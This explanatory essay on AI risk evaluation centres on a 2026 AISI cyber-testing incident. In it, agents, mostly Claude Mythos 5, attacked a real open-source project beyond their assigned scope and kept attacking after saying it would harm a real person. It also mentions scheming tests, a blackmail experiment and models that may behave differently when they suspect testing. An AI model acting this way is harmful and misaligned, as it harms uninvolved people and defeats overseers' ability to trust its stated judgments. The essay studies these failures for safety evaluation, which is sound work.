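In July 2026, an AISI test of models' capability also became an unplanned test of their propensity. In the test, a cybersecurity challenge, agents had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attacked a public open-source software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The maintainer stopped the attack, and AISI found no evidence of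 real-world harm.

Nobody had assigned Mythos 5 that target. It picked the project as a way to finish the challenge it had been given. The model therefore selected a target within an assigned task, and its success rate on the challenge would not have shown this. In the product, q was 21% in these runs, and the harm stayed at zero mainly because people outside the test were careful.

The 21% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, although similar behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. The runs also weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used things an earlier one had left online.

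Replays give better evidence about what affected the choice. Researchers at Anthropic and AISI resumed the recorded session from chosen points, using simulated internet responses so that no real person was at risk. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one such point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

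The timing of a warning made a large difference. When Anthropic's researchers edited Mythos 5's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people, it attacked in 13% of replays instead of 83%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and attributes it to the model's progress notes, which described the plan as already settled. A q measured at the start of a session may therefore be a poor predictor of the same choice several hours later.

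In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI compared what models did with what they said. They resumed the session just before Mythos 5 acted against the project, and added to its summary of earlier work up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every replay that included all 16. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays.

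Timing may explain why this seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an early warning prevented most attacks. AISI's replays began when the model was about to act, and its plan was probably already set.

Six of the seven models in these replays, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. A developer who relied on interviews would have rated most of these models as much safer than their behaviour justified.

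More capable models don't necessarily behave better. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### What a low-risk judgement depends on

Developers now make both kinds of argument in their risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. These claims concern p, q and the safeguards that reduce opportunities or block attempts. It matters which claim the overall conclusion depends on most, because some may stop being true sooner than others.

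Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but their confidence came mainly from its models' limited capabilities and less from alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

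Low risk that depends mostly on low p may not last, because each new generation of models can do more. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. That threshold concerns a different danger, but the finding suggests that arguments based on a model's inability can weaken quickly.

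Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter lists propensities separately from capabilities as sources of systemic risk, including tendencies to deceive, to disregard the law and to resist changes to goals. But the code calls for developers to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are roughly the tools and access it has. The "and/or" seems to let a developer assess some risks by capability alone. The list of propensities also doesn't mention a model's preferences among ordinary, harmless tasks, so a developer could follow the code closely and never measure whether its agent neglects the bug that corrupts files.

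### Which to test first

There are good reasons to test capability first. Testers can usually check whether a model succeeded, and a model can't fake a skill it lacks. If it plainly can't do a harmful task, testers don't need to ask the harder question of whether it would. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of whether models will misbehave as still at an early stage.

Some of those tests have also been poor. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 AISI report on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that people don't want. The report criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's researchers kept removing a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. Such a result shows that the behaviour is possible, but not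 how often the model would choose it when it had alternatives. The researchers defended the experiment as a way to show people what the risks look like.

The main reply is that an inability argument needs an upper bound on ability, and a capability score gives only a lower bound. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

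Waiting for a dangerous capability to appear before testing propensity is also risky, because a new tool or a little extra training can quickly supply the missing skill. Simulated tools like those in PropensityBench let testers check in advance whether a model would choose to use such a capability. The faults that AISI criticised in 2025 can be corrected. For example, the replays of the July attack had control conditions that showed which changes affected the model's choice.

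Testing capability first therefore makes sense for harms a model is probably far from being able to cause. For cyberattacks, the strongest models are past that point, and a developer needs evidence about q now. Even good evidence will only show that q is below about 3/n, which is too high a limit for an agent that acts millions of times and could do serious damage with a single action. The remaining option is to give the model fewer opportunities to cause harm. Since the July attack, AISI's testers have had to justify internet access for each evaluation, which they could previously allow by default.
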